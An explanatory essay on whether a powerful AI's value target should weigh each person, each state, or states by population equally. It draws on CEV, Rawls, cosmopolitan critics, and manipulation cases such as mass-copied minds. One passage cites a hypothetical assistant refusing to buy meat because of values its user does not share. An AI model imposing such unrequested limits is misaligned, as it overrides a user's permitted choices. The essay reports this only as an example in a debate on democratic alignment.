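# Persons or nation-states as the units of equal weight in an AI's value target

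## What has to be decided when an AI is to serve everyone equally

A value target is what the makers of an AI build it to pursue or serve. If the AI is powerful enough to shape the world's future, choosing its target is a political matter, because whoever chooses it decides a great deal for people who had no say. Some writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, have long held that such an AI should serve all of humanity equally. This answer is incomplete unless it specifies what counts equally. It could be each person, or each state, so that Iceland and India weigh the same, or each state in proportion to its population.

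The best-known version of the answer is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) as the goal for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. To extrapolate someone's volition is to work out what they would want if they were better placed to judge. People do this for one another all the time. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an online reference page that Yudkowsky mainly wrote, gives an example. Someone asks a friend to fetch orange juice from the refrigerator. The friend finds lemonade but no orange juice, figures that the other would ask for lemonade if he knew what was in there, and brings that.

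Under CEV, the AI works out what everybody would want if they knew what it knows, had time to consider all the arguments, and understood and controlled themselves better. In the 2004 version, people also "grow up farther together", so the calculation includes how they would influence one another. The AI then acts on the wishes that most of them would share. Where they would still disagree, it leaves them alone.

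The extrapolation base is the set of people or groups whose values go into this calculation. For CEV, it is every human now alive. Yudkowsky meant the procedure only as a starting point, which extrapolated humanity could replace or change, for instance by admitting chimpanzees to the base in the next round. The starting base still matters because its members decide on any such change. Yudkowsky admitted that the programmers, too, make a decision when they hand decisions to humanity.

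### Why CEV takes in all of humanity

Yudkowsky's first reason is that the people who write the code are "ordinary shmucks" who "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". Building the AI first gives them no moral privilege. He imagined an objector asking whether CEV is unfair to Dennis, a man who thinks it fair that he should own the world outright. Yudkowsky replied by asking what general policy the objector would recommend to a programmer who deletes the adviser's name from any advice before reading it. Under that rule, hardly anyone would tell the programmer to listen to Dennis.

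The second reason is to keep the peace. Yudkowsky wanted a procedure that gives present-day people no motive to fight over how the AI starts out, and people left out of the base have an obvious reason to seize the project or race against it. In his deliberately hostile example, al-Qaeda programmers are about to build a superintelligence and sincerely fear getting it wrong. They ask themselves what advice they would give an atheist American Jew in the same position. He would never take the advice to follow the Qur'an, and they cannot get him to include only Islam, so the best advice they can hope he will accept is to extrapolate beyond his present opinions and include the whole world. Yudkowsky took that advice himself, though he did not know whether two equally careful projects would still find something to fight over.

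The argument works against any base that favours a named person or group, but it is less help in choosing the units. There is no named favourite in either "every person counts the same" or "every state counts the same", and an adviser whose name the programmer has struck out could recommend either. Yudkowsky assumed the units were persons. His imagined terrorists worry that only a quarter of the world is Islamic, which is a share of people rather than of states.

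On Arbital, Yudkowsky later put more weight on agreement between rivals. Suppose two physicists disagree about the mass of the electron. Each would object to an AI with the other's figure built in, and neither would like the average, but both could accept an AI that weighs evidence properly and reaches its own figure. CEV is supposed to work the same way for values. Alice may suspect that her extrapolated wishes differ from Bob's, but until someone computes them, she can give Carol, Dennis and Evelyn little reason why the AI should follow hers. Extrapolating everyone is then the Schelling point, the option people converge on without negotiation because it stands out. Yudkowsky thinks CEV is much too difficult for a first advanced AI, and presents it as a goal for a later one that rivals could agree on in advance.

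Yudkowsky draws the boundary at "the people who are still alive", which is simple and takes in everyone in the current political process. The dead could have a claim, since some of them, such as the physicist Leo Szilard, contributed to the work, but they cannot complain about being left out, and the living can always decide to include them. He leaves out animals because they do not sponsor AI projects or withdraw support from them, and people who care about animals can use some of their own influence to protect them. Infants and uncontacted tribes cannot support or oppose anything either, but Yudkowsky includes them because they will be present in the future that the AI shapes, ignoring them would be nasty, their relatives might take offence, and including them keeps the boundary simple.

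Those answers rest on two different grounds: decency toward people who will have to live with the result, and the need to satisfy anyone who could make trouble. An uncontacted tribe has a strong claim on the first ground and almost none on the second. One commenter on *Moral Alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong that proposes aligning AI to all sentient beings, defends the second ground alone, arguing that a place in the base reflects whom one has to coordinate with to get the AI built and has nothing to do with moral status. Taken strictly, that principle makes the person rule harder to defend, because the parties one has to coordinate with include governments, and some of them matter far more than others.

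### The objection from current influence

A commenter on the Arbital page doubted that "everyone alive, equally" is much of a Schelling point, because too many other rules have a case. In the commenter's example, Alice wants equal weight for each living person, while Bob wants it for every creature whose wishes an AI could plausibly extrapolate. Carol, who is rich, wants weight to follow current influence in the world. Dennis wants to count all humans who have ever lived, and Evelyn, who has many children, wants to count future generations. The commenter wrote that these people may lack moral arguments for their positions but could surely still disagree.

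The commenter's stronger objection is that equal weight per person works against Yudkowsky's own aim. If the purpose is to stop people fighting over the AI, the natural rule would give each party enough influence that it has no reason to defect. Equal weight per person would instead massively reduce the influence of "almost every researcher, investor, and regulator", whose cooperation the project needs. The commenter compared the choice to one facing someone who becomes dictator of the world tomorrow and wishes to behave decently. He could divide all resources equally among the living or leave everything as it is, and people would justifiably object to both.

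One reply is that abundance solves the problem. In the LessWrong discussion *The goal should be to cause the future to be great*, a participant argues that people's self-interested preferences mostly concern how their own lives go, and that the universe has enough resources for different people to live very different lives. The Arbital commenter had anticipated this argument and accepted it for people who want a happy, normal life. But many people, the commenter said, also have preferences about the world at large, and those compete because realizing any of them uses up resources. That answer seems right, though incomplete, and it applies especially to governments, which seldom aim only at their own comfort.

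The reply to the comment expressed doubt that the commenter would be satisfied. It pointed to two new sections of the page, one on why to include everyone and one on what to do if most of humanity turned out to be selfish. The second gives the project's contributors a check on the result. Neither section shows that a powerful party would accept such a large cut.

The same disagreement came up under *Moral Alignment*. One side held that people are still most likely to converge on one vote for each living human. On this view, simplicity matters a lot because the parties will want to inspect the AI's instructions, and because any reasonable allocation is so much better than a fight for world domination that quibbling over details makes no sense. The other side expected a negotiation among a few powerful people, some of them representing nations, to end in an ad hoc distribution, and knew of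 no bargaining problem that had ever been solved by weighing the preferences of everyone in the world equally.

These commenters are partly answering different questions, one about which rule to back and the other about which outcome to predict. But the objection identifies a real weakness in equal weight per person, which ignores what a party could get without an agreement, even though its motive to fight depends on that. How serious this weakness is for a leading power depends on its prospects outside a deal, which the commenter did not estimate.

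### Three choices inside "equally"

Alice and Carol both include all living people and no one else. They disagree only about how much weight each person should have. So an argument for including everyone is not yet an argument for giving each person equal weight, since a base made up of states would also include nearly everyone alive through their citizenship.

Serving everyone equally involves three choices: which unit to count (here, a person or a state), how much weight each unit gets, and who supplies each unit's values. Three rules combine these choices in different ways.

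- Under the person rule, every living person has the same weight, whatever their country.
- Under the state rule, every state has the same weight, whatever its population.
- Under the population rule, every state has one set of values, weighted by the number of its people.

The person rule and the population rule can give a country the same total weight and still produce different results, because the person rule takes in each citizen's values while the population rule takes in a single set for the whole nation. The population rule therefore needs a spokesman for the nation, which might be its government, a survey, an assembly, or a calculation from its citizens' values. CEV needs no spokesman because the AI works directly from what it knows of each person's mind. Yudkowsky was wary of such spokesmen even in small matters. He wrote that if a man called Fred has heard the argument and still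 disagrees, one should not believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's real wishes. The 2004 proposal hardly mentions states, and does so mainly to say that the starting procedure would take no position on disputes such as whether Germany or France gets Alsace-Lorraine.

Developers make these choices even when they never discuss them. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, show how this happens when present-day language models are trained. Human annotators pick the better of two responses, and developers fit a scoring function to their picks. If the annotators disagree about what good behaviour is, the function has to combine their views into a single score. According to Halpern and colleagues, in an idealized case with unlimited comparisons and freedom to give each response any score, the standard method ranks responses by their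 Borda score, which is the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative. The developers have thus adopted an eighteenth-century voting rule, perhaps without meaning to. The unit of weight is the annotator, so a person unlike the annotators has, in effect, very little weight.

### Weights as a formula

A weighted sum puts the three choices in one line:

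W(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ uᵢ(x)

Here x is an outcome the AI could bring about. The letter i runs over the units, so deciding what to count means deciding what i stands for. The number uᵢ(x) measures how good x is by the values of unit i, so deciding who supplies those values means deciding where uᵢ comes from. The weight wᵢ is how much unit i counts. The symbol Σ means "add up over all units", and W(x) is the outcome's total score. The AI looks for the x with the highest W(x). If the weights add up to 1, the person rule gives each of n people a weight of 1/n.

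In the sum, as in CEV, a strong minority preference can outweigh a weak majority one. Yudkowsky wrote that a faint, confused preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. If, among a hundred people with equal weights, sixty would each gain 1 from a change and ten would each lose 7, the change scores 60 − 70 = −10 before dividing by a hundred, and the AI does not make it. The formula is otherwise cruder than CEV, which requires more agreement to bring something about than to prevent it, and discounts wishes that are confused or hard to predict. Leaving out these features makes the effect of the weights easier to see.

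Equal weights guarantee equal influence only if the uᵢ share a scale. Multiplying one person's uᵢ by ten has the same effect as multiplying that person's weight by ten, so the designer needs a way to make the numbers comparable, and the obvious methods can go badly wrong. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* examines an AI that rescales everyone's values to have the same variance (the average squared distance from the mean) and then maximizes the sum. In a group of Bob and billions of ordinary people, Bob gets complete control if he gives the top score to exactly one option and the bottom score to every other.

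With N options, Bob's scores are almost all identical, so their spread is tiny, and rescaling stretches the gap between his favourite and the rest to about √N. Someone who rates half the options good and half bad has a gap of 2, so eight billion such people, all opposed to Bob's favourite, have a combined gap of 16 billion. Bob outweighs them once N passes about 2.6 × 10²⁰, and sixty-eight independent yes-or-no choices produce more options than that. This problem can arise whether the units are persons or states, so it does not favour either, but "equal weight" is meaningless without a sensible common scale.

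A weight in a value target also differs from a vote and from property. A vote records only which side someone takes on a single decision, so 51 votes beat 49 however much the 49 care, whereas a weight applies to every outcome the AI compares, and strength of feeling enters through uᵢ. Property gives its owner a separate portion to use as they like, but a weight of one eight-billionth gives a person only a very slight influence on the choice of the whole future.

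Writers often use votes and property as stand-ins for weight anyway. Yudkowsky speaks of a vote in his line about the programmers, Arbital describes people spending their "share of Earth's destiny-determination", and the commenter's dictator divides up resources. This does little harm when the point is only that one person has more influence than another, but it misleads when people care about what happens in a world they share. Dividing up land lets a vegan and a cattle farmer each live as they prefer on their own part, but if the vegan wants no cattle farming anywhere, the AI has to rank a future with cattle farming against one without it.

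## Equal weight for each person

Under the person rule, the vegan and the cattle farmer have the same weight as anyone else. To rank possible futures by this rule, the designers have to fix a list of people at some date, obtain or model each person's values, put those values on a common scale, and add them up.

### From a list to a ranking

Giving each person equal weight requires a list of everyone alive on a set date, because about 130 million people are born and about 60 million die each year. It also requires a test of who is a person, which is easy for now but may get harder if software gains some claim to personhood. Citizenship doesn't affect a person's weight, so a stateless refugee has the same weight as a head of government.

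If people are asked about their values, their answers depend on what they know and, in some countries, on what they dare to say. CEV instead works from a model of each person's mind. Yudkowsky thought a rough model might be enough, because the AI is estimating what the population would want rather than what any one member would. In his example, the AI is 99% confident that a perfect calculation would show between 78% and 82% of people agreeing on something.

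That standard is too low for small groups. A random sample of 100,000 people would estimate humanity's views much more precisely than in the example, but it would very probably include nobody from a people of 1,000. The AI would have to guess their values from everyone else's, which matters if the question is what happens to their land. So equal weight requires roughly equal accuracy for each person as well as an accurate total. But a detailed enough simulation of a person might itself be a person. Yudkowsky considered ruling out such simulations but worried that this could bias the result.

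Finding a common scale is harder still. The previous section showed how one method of rescaling gives Bob complete control. The underlying difficulty, as Shulman and Bostrom (2020) explain in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, is that a person's choices determine their utility function only up to a change of units and zero point. Someone who scores peace at 10, an uneasy truce at 6 and war at 0 would make the same choices, even between gambles, if the scores were 100, 60 and 0. Choices alone therefore cannot show that one person wants peace more than another does.

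Some methods try to give everyone an "equal say" using only the structure of their preferences. Shulman and Bostrom object that such methods might give a digital thermostat the same weight as a complex mind, and that they ignore the emotional signs by which people judge how badly someone wants something. They also cite a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which shows that a weighted sum is the best way to combine utilities under certain assumptions. The theorem does not specify the weights, so making them equal needs a separate moral argument.

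Once the scale exists, adding up values is simple, but there are other ways to combine them. Arbital refers to a "parliamentary model" that the philosopher Nick Bostrom devised for a person unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory has delegates in an imaginary parliament, who give way on matters they care little about to win the ones they care about most. Replacing the theories with people gives another way to weight everyone equally. Unlike a sum, a negotiation needs a fallback in case the delegates can't agree, and a bad choice of fallback can ruin the scheme.

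### Why persons?

The moral case for counting persons comes from cosmopolitan political philosophy. Charles Beitz argued in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979) that states should not be thought of as large persons. A state has no mind or life of its own, so its claim to be left alone depends on how justly its institutions treat the people in it. Thomas Pogge, in *Cosmopolitanism and Sovereignty* (1992), divided the cosmopolitan view into three claims. The first is that human beings are the ultimate units of moral concern, and families, tribes and states matter only through their members. The second is that every living human being has this status equally, and the third is that everyone must recognize it, not just the person's compatriots. John Rawls, whose theory of justice both men drew on, disagreed and based his account of international justice on peoples rather than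 individuals.

If each state had equal weight in the value target, a woman who moved from India to Iceland would gain a much larger share of the weight, though she would be no more important than before. Shulman and Bostrom observe that states are generally more generous to their own citizens than to poorer foreigners who would benefit more, a practice that cosmopolitans criticize. But giving each person equal weight does not require her to be impartial. If she cares more about her compatriots than about strangers, that preference is one of her values and is counted with the others.

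Pogge's claims do not by themselves imply that a value target should give each person equal weight. Someone can believe that only persons ultimately matter and also think that states are a good way to look after them. Pogge himself separated the moral claim from any call for a world state. Concern for a person also differs from support for everything that person wants. A man's health matters as much as anyone's, but his values may include a wish that his neighbour's daughters stay out of school, and a plain sum of people's values would give weight to that wish too.

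The democratic case starts from the idea that people should have a say in what affects them. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, object that a small number of decision-makers settle most of the important questions in AI development. They want collective input at every stage, from whether to build a system at all to what it optimizes, and they count everyone affected as a stakeholder. But they also think different groups may deserve different weights at different stages, and that a democratic process should set them. Their argument therefore supports including everyone more clearly than it supports weighting them equally. A vote on the weights would also need initial weights for the voters.

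In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) argue that supporters of asking everyone have yet to prove that it produces better results than asking experts in ethics. One argument for asking everyone is that people know best what is good for them. Supporters would have to show that this holds for AI alignment, and explain the cases where people seem to vote against their own interests.

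Another argument uses Condorcet's jury theorem. If 10,001 voters judge independently and each is right 51% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each is right only 49% of the time, that falls to about 2%. Steingrüber and Baum point out that real voters almost never meet the theorem's original conditions, that a panel of experts could also invoke it, and that it assumes there is a correct answer. The last point is awkward for people who want a vote because they doubt that there is a correct answer or that anyone can know it.

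Steingrüber and Baum see more promise in an argument from coercion. If a personal assistant refuses to buy meat because of values its user does not share, somebody else's morality is limiting what the user can do. For the argument to work, supporters of democratic alignment must show that alignment can coerce people, that this would be unjustified, that a democratic procedure would justify it, and that experts could not avoid the problem in some other way. Steingrüber and Baum find difficulties with all four claims. For instance, the user may be able to switch to another assistant or walk to the shop, in which case there is no coercion.

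The argument is stronger for an AI that shapes the whole future than for a shopping assistant, because nobody can opt out of that future. But any democratic procedure rests on normative assumptions, such as the equality of votes, that some of the people affected might reject. Equal weight per person is one such assumption, and a vote of equal persons cannot establish it without already assuming it. The case for equal weight therefore has to rest mainly on the cosmopolitan argument.

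### Who is on the list?

Infants and uncontacted tribes are on Yudkowsky's list for the reasons in the previous section. Arbital treats cryonics patients the same way if they turn out to be retrievable. These are people whose bodies or brains were preserved at very low temperature in the hope of reviving them. But listing someone does not settle what that person's values are.

In 2004, Yudkowsky argued against a rival design in which the AI gives every individual their own wish. If an AI extrapolated a six-month-old from the infant's mind alone, the result might not want to become an ordinary human being, because that expectation comes from genes and parents and is not in the infant's psychology. People with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease might similarly lack the complexity to want a rescue that nearly everyone else would want for them. In a collective calculation, other people's values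 can also support the infant growing up.

For people with dementia, an alternative is to use the values they held before the illness, as a living will does. Either way, someone else decides which version of the patient counts. So the person rule still needs something like a spokesman, in a small way, and not only in rare cases, since children under five make up roughly a twelfth of humanity.

Uncontacted peoples raise a different problem, because an AI would have to extrapolate their values far beyond what they now know. Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI. Fred does not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he would certainly not want an AI to fill the solar system with paperclips, so giving him equal weight on that question is meaningful. He would need years of education to take a view on the finer points of an AI's design, and different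 courses of learning would turn him into different people. The view that receives his weight on those points would depend partly on which education the AI imagines for him.

Yudkowsky's proposal on Arbital includes only the living, who could choose to include the dead later. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) argue for considering the dead from the start, since carrying out dead people's wishes arguably benefits them. They think it possible that past generations should be equal beneficiaries, and very plausible that they should get some consideration, such as more than 1% of humanity's allocation. By common estimates, around 117 billion people have ever lived, so equal weight for all of them would leave the living with about 7%. The AI would also have to reconstruct the values of people about whom almost no evidence survives. Including only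 the living is more convenient, but it gives them the 93% of the weight that would otherwise go to the dead.

### Adding names to the list

Any rule that gives each person equal weight rewards whoever can create more people. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, described the most extreme version in 2010. In his scenario, Dr. Evil learns that his rivals are a week away from running CEV. He cannot overtake them, but he can scan his brain and run it as software, so he makes a trillion copies of himself. He can store them all because identical copies compress to almost nothing, and he gives each one a slightly different experience in case the AI would count exact duplicates as one person. If the AI counts every copy, the other eight billion people together have less than 1% of the weight.

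Human reproduction is slow, and children may not share their parents' views. Shulman and Bostrom point out that software has neither limitation, so population changes that would take humans centuries could happen within a fraction of a lifetime. If digital minds became the majority, ordinary democratic principles would give them political control. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify one person, one vote or regulate the production of such minds.

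A fixed cut-off date seems to be the simplest defence, but announcing a future date would tell Dr. Evil how long he has to add supporters. A past date would stop him from adding any, but a list that closed ten years ago would leave out well over a billion children. It would also include people who have died since. If the designers remove the dead, an attacker can still shift the result by killing opponents. If they keep them, the AI has to work out the values of people whose minds it can no longer examine.

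The date is also somewhat arbitrary. Some populations grew much faster than others between 1925 and 2025, so choosing one of those years over the other would shift weight between parts of the world. Dr. Evil might ask why their growth is legitimate and his is not. One answer is that he made his copies to control the result, whereas hardly anyone has children for that reason. A date set before anyone could copy a mind would exclude his copies without requiring a judgment about motives.

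The best version of the defence probably sets the date shortly before the announcement and keeps the recently dead on the list. This leaves out relatively few children, and the AI would have good evidence about most of those who had died. It would also exclude all later digital minds, including those not made to rig the count. That is hard to reconcile with Shulman and Bostrom's proposed principle that two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, however they came into existence. Under CEV, the people on the list could still decide to admit later digital minds.

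Shulman and Bostrom suggest another defence, in which anyone who makes duplicates must share their voting power with the duplicates. Dr. Evil and his trillion copies would then have one person's weight between them, so he would gain nothing. Shulman and Bostrom argue that this need not discriminate against software, because human societies would probably adopt a similar rule if people could duplicate themselves. The rule works less well for newly designed minds, which are not copies of anyone, or for copies that have lived apart for decades.

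Making copies share one person's weight also separates influence from welfare. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience, other things being equal. A trillion suffering copies could then matter a trillion times as much as one but still share one person's weight, so their protection would depend on whether others cared about them.

The population rule can be manipulated in the same way, since a nation's weight rises with its population. Under the state rule, adding people doesn't change the weights, though adding states would.

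### Majorities that do not care, and minorities that want harm

Even if the list is honest, the people on it might want something terrible. Yudkowsky worried in 2004 that only 20% of humanity might turn out to care about being nice, even after extrapolation. The other 80% would not vote for a hell they would have to live in, but they might let anyone with enough computing power do whatever they liked, including creating innocent sentient beings and torturing them, since the 80% would lose nothing by it. They might also vote to disenfranchise the 20%.

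A weighted sum gives the minority some protection, but 20 people can stop a rule that benefits the other 80 only if each of the 20 loses more than four times what each of the 80 gains. According to Arbital, a small minority would probably be able to protect animals in this way, because few people would gain much from hurting them in a world with a superintelligence.

In its hard case, 90% of people want to own artificial people as slaves, and enjoy being "God-Emperors" so much that even strong opposition fails. The victims have no weight because they do not exist when the list closes, so only other people's concern can protect them. A base made up of states would also leave them out, and their fate would depend on whether the spokesmen cared.

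Yudkowsky refused to solve the problem by writing a bill of rights into the starting procedure. If he wrote down ten rights, he thought, he would get at least three wrong, and choosing them would amount to taking over the world. He allowed for an off switch, perhaps held by a "Last Judge" who looks at the outcome and answers only yes or no. In Arbital's more elaborate version, the AI first extrapolates everyone, then extrapolates the project's contributors, weighted by how much they contributed, and gives them a yes-or-no vote on the result. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again but discards the parts of people's decision-making that, given unchecked power, would ignore everyone else. The contributors then vote again, and if they reject this version too, the AI shuts down.

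The justification for discarding those parts is neat, since anyone who thinks it fine to act unilaterally is in no position to complain. But giving the contributors a vote sacrifices some of the equality that the person rule was meant to secure. Although they cannot rewrite the result, they are the only people on the list who can veto it.

A small minority can be just as dangerous if the AI combines people's values through bargaining. Thomas Cederborg argues this in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, a post about the parliamentary version. In Bostrom's original model, if the delegates fail to agree, the fallback is a random dictator, so each delegate has a chance of getting complete control. With equal weights everyone has the same chance, which looks fair.

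In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky restated the argument with numbers. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create Hell for everyone else, and Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. Score Heaven as 1, nothing as 0 and Hell as −100, and assume that any other dictator would create Heaven for all. For an ordinary person, the lottery is then worth

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

This is slightly worse for the ordinary delegates than getting nothing, so they would rather give the 1% every resource in the universe, in return for a promise to do no harm, than let the talks fail. How much the 1% get would depend on how hard each side bargains, but the fallback makes it possible for them to get everything.

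If Hell is h times as bad as Heaven is good, the lottery has negative value once the share of people who want Hell exceeds 1/(1 + h). With h at 100, this threshold is just under 1%. With h at a million, about 8,000 people worldwide would be enough. If 2% of people want Hell and h is 100, the lottery is worth −1.02, so ordinary people would do better to accept a deal that includes some actual harm.

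Yudkowsky agreed with Cederborg that this was "more-than-sufficient reason" not to use a random dictator as the fallback. He added that anyone who could not reliably spot the problem, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV, and that unenhanced humans probably should not attempt it anyway.

The problem comes from the fallback, not from giving each person equal weight. If the AI adds up the same people's values, and the 1% score Heaven at 0, Hell beats Heaven only if each of them scores Hell above 9,999. A parliament whose fallback is to leave the world as it is would also remove their threat. Using states as the unit would not help. If the AI picked one of the 193 United Nations member states at random, two governments that wanted Hell would be enough to make the lottery worse than nothing.

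Cederborg's remedy is to give each individual meaningful influence over whether the AI adopts preferences that refer to her. The neighbour's daughters would then have a special say over the man's wish to keep them out of school, and the 1% could not so easily bargain with other people's suffering. This goes beyond equal weight, because each person would count for more in decisions about her own treatment. It also requires someone to decide which preferences are about whom. For example, the vegan's wish for a world without cattle farming is about the cattle, but the farmer could fairly say it is also about him.

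## Equal weight for each state

Cederborg's remedy would give each person a special say over her own treatment. International law has long given states a similar protection. Article 2 of the 1945 United Nations Charter bases the UN on "the sovereign equality of all its Members" and bars it from intervening in essentially domestic matters, except to enforce the peace. The state rule would apply this equality to an AI's value target, giving each of the 193 member states 1/193 of the weight, about 0.52%, whether it has nine thousand people or 1.5 billion.

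Sovereign equality is a principle about legal standing. No state has legal authority over another, and each has one vote in the UN General Assembly. But the Assembly mostly issues recommendations, while the Security Council makes binding decisions on peace and security, which any of its five permanent members can veto. The states that wrote equality into the UN Charter did not apply it to the decisions they cared about most, and an AI's value target would matter to them at least as much.

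The UN Charter recognizes the equality of persons and peoples as well as states. Its preamble affirms the equal rights "of men and women and of nations large and small", and Article 1 adds the equal rights of peoples. Kurds, for example, are equal as persons and as a people, but they have no state. The distinction between peoples and states matters because the best philosophical case for something like equal weight for each state concerns peoples.

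### Fair terms between peoples

John Rawls made the case for treating peoples as equals in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He had earlier tried to work out what justice requires within one society by imagining negotiators who each represent a citizen but do not know that citizen's talents, religion or tastes. Since no negotiator can favour the citizen they represent, whatever they agree on should be fair. For relations between societies, Rawls imagined negotiators who each represent a people but do not know the size of its population. They agree on rules of conduct, such as keeping treaties, staying out of one another's affairs and fighting only in self-defence.

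Rawls gave equal standing to liberal peoples and to "decent" ones, which need not be democratic. A decent people is peaceful, respects basic human rights and consults its members through the groups they belong to, so that a religious minority can object to a policy and officials owe it an answer. He thought liberal peoples should tolerate such societies much as liberal citizens tolerate one another's beliefs. Pogge (2004) points out in *The Incoherence Between Rawls's Theories of Justice* that Rawls denied equal standing to "outlaw states", to societies too burdened to govern themselves well, and to "benevolent absolutisms". A list of units based on these principles would be much shorter than the UN's.

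Rawls was not writing about AI, but his method is easy to apply to weights. A cautious negotiator who might represent any of the listed peoples would want equal weight for each people, because most countries are small and weights based on population would probably leave the negotiator's people with less. If the negotiator instead represents an unknown living person, that person has about one chance in six of being Indian and less than one in 800,000 of being from Tuvalu, a Pacific island state. The same caution then favours equal weight for each person. The result depends on whether the designer has the negotiator represent a people or a person, so the choice of peoples needs a separate defence.

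*Rawls's framework for global justice* (2011) discusses why Rawls began with peoples, and quotes Philip Pettit, who called Rawls's work on the subject "notorious for its anti-cosmopolitan stance". Beitz (2000) says in *Rawls's Law of peoples* that Rawls differs from cosmopolitans mainly because he tends to regard societies as moral agents, with their own interests and responsibility for their past actions. Pogge objects that individuals then drop out altogether, since Rawls's negotiators want their people to remain independent, equal and stable, and beyond that have no reason to care how poor anyone is. Rawls accepted that his arrangement was fair to peoples and "not to individual persons".

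Rawls argued that individuals had to be left out to accommodate decent societies. Pogge answers that decent societies, as Rawls defines them, are also committed to the good of their members, so they could accept terms that gave individuals' interests some weight. Pogge had already asked, in *Rawls on International Justice* (2001), why Rawls accommodates non-liberal societies abroad but not non-liberal citizens at home.

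The critics also doubt that the world divides neatly into peoples. Pogge mentions the Kurds, Chechens, Maori and Sami, and asks whether a people is defined by passport, culture, descent or choice, and whether someone can belong to several. Buchanan (2000), in *Rawls's Law of Peoples*, argues that the populations of actual states are not peoples in Rawls's sense, and that Rawls therefore has no principles for conflicts between groups inside a state. He describes Rawls's principles as rules for "a vanished Westphalian world" of self-contained sovereign states. This objection is stronger against the state rule than against Rawls, who could at least refuse to call a state's population a people.

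Defenders of national self-determination can hold that individuals are what ultimately matters, without regarding nations as large persons. Avishai Margalit and Joseph Raz argue in *National Self-Determination* (1990) that people's lives go better when the groups that shaped them flourish, and that a group may need to govern itself to flourish. Stephen Macedo, replying to Rawls's cosmopolitan critics, stresses the moral importance of collective self-government. Pogge agrees that a self-governing group should bear a disproportionate share of the good and bad results of its decisions. But he would not make it bear all of them, because some fall on later generations, or on people at the bottom of a decent hierarchy who had no part in the decision.

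Self-government is a good reason to let Icelanders decide how Iceland runs its schools, but a much weaker reason to give Iceland as much influence as India over what happens in India. A defender of equal weight for states can reply that a country has no separate affairs once an AI shapes the whole future. Under the person rule, if everyone else gained slightly from a future in which Icelandic died out, the language would survive only if each Icelander stood to lose about 20,600 times as much as each other person gained. That is a serious worry, but protecting each people's control over its own affairs would address it more directly than giving states equal weight on everything. This protection could also cover the Sami, who have no state.

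### What 193 equal shares amount to

Suppose a state's score for an outcome is the average of its citizens' scores. If state s has nₛ people, the AI then maximizes

W(x) = Σₛ (1/193) × (1/nₛ) × Σₚ uₚ(x)

where p runs over the people of s. Each person's weight is 1/(193 × nₛ). It matters that the designers use an average. If they used each state's total, the larger number of people would cancel the smaller weight per person, and the result would be the person rule under another name. If a government supplies the score, 1/(193 × nₛ) is only the state's weight divided by its population, and an ordinary citizen may have no influence at all.

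Tuvalu has 9,362 people and India 1,476,625,576, according to Worldometer's *Population by Country*, which uses UN estimates for 2026. The 193 cancels when one per-person weight is divided by the other, so the ratio is

1,476,625,576 ÷ 9,362 ≈ 157,700

If every state had equal weight, one Tuvaluan would count as much as 157,700 Indians. *All countries*, a table from the French demographic institute INED, lists a world population of 8,300,677,000, which averages about 43.0 million people for each of 193 states. Citizens of a country that size would have the same weight whether states or persons were weighted equally.

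| Country | Population, 2026 | Weight of one person (person rule = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Tuvalu | 9,362 | 4,594 |
| Iceland | 402,329 | 107 |
| Yemen | 42,961,653 | 1.00 |
| United States | 349,035,494 | 0.12 |
| India | 1,476,625,576 | 0.03 |

Only 36 member states have more than 43.0 million people. About 80% of humanity lives in them, and together they would have 18.7% of the weight.

The smallest share of humanity that could make up a majority of states is easy to find. A majority of 193 is 97, so one sorts the members by population and adds up the 97 smallest, from Hungary with 9.6 million down to Tuvalu:

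285.3 million ÷ 8,300.7 million ≈ 3.4%

Indonesia alone, with 287.9 million people, has more people than the 97 least populous states combined. If all states had equally strong preferences between two futures, these 97 could outweigh the other 96, where nearly everyone else lives. The 97 include Norway, Laos, Libya, Singapore and Eritrea and would seldom all agree, so ordinary disagreements between states would be less lopsided than this limiting case.

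### People the list leaves out

Giving each state equal weight requires a list of states, and the obvious one is the UN's membership. Taiwan is not a member, although it has 23.0 million people, more than each of 133 members. The AI's designers could leave the Taiwanese out or count them as part of China, whose government claims the island. In the second case, a government that does not rule the Taiwanese might supply the values attributed to them. Taiwan could not easily fix this by applying to join, because under Article 4 of the UN Charter the General Assembly can admit a new member only on the Security Council's recommendation, which China can veto.

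The State of Palestine has 5.7 million people, more than 77 of the UN's members, but it is only an observer there. The designers could add observer states to the list, but that would also give the Holy See, whose Vatican City has fewer than a thousand residents, the same weight as India. It would still leave out the 611,000 people of Western Sahara, most of which Morocco controls. Whoever draws up the list has to take a position on each of these disputes, even if only by leaving a territory off.

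Giving each state equal weight could leave out people who are citizens of no state. Governments and agencies reported about 4.5 million stateless people at the end of 2025, according to UK for UNHCR, a charity that supports the UN's refugee agency. Each of the 67 smallest UN members has a smaller population than that. The Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority from Myanmar, are the largest stateless group. UNHCR's *Global Trends Report 2025* (2026) counts 1.8 million of them, including about 1.2 million refugees in Bangladesh. If a state's share covers only its citizens, the Rohingya have no weight. If it covers residents, those 1.2 million become part of Bangladesh's share, and its government may speak for them.

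Minorities with citizenship have a different problem. Most Kurds live in Turkey, Iran, Iraq and Syria. If each state divided its weight equally among its people, a Kurd in Syria would have 3.3 times the weight of a Kurd in Turkey, because Syria has fewer people. If governments spoke for their states, the Kurds might have very little weight anywhere, despite numbering in the tens of millions.

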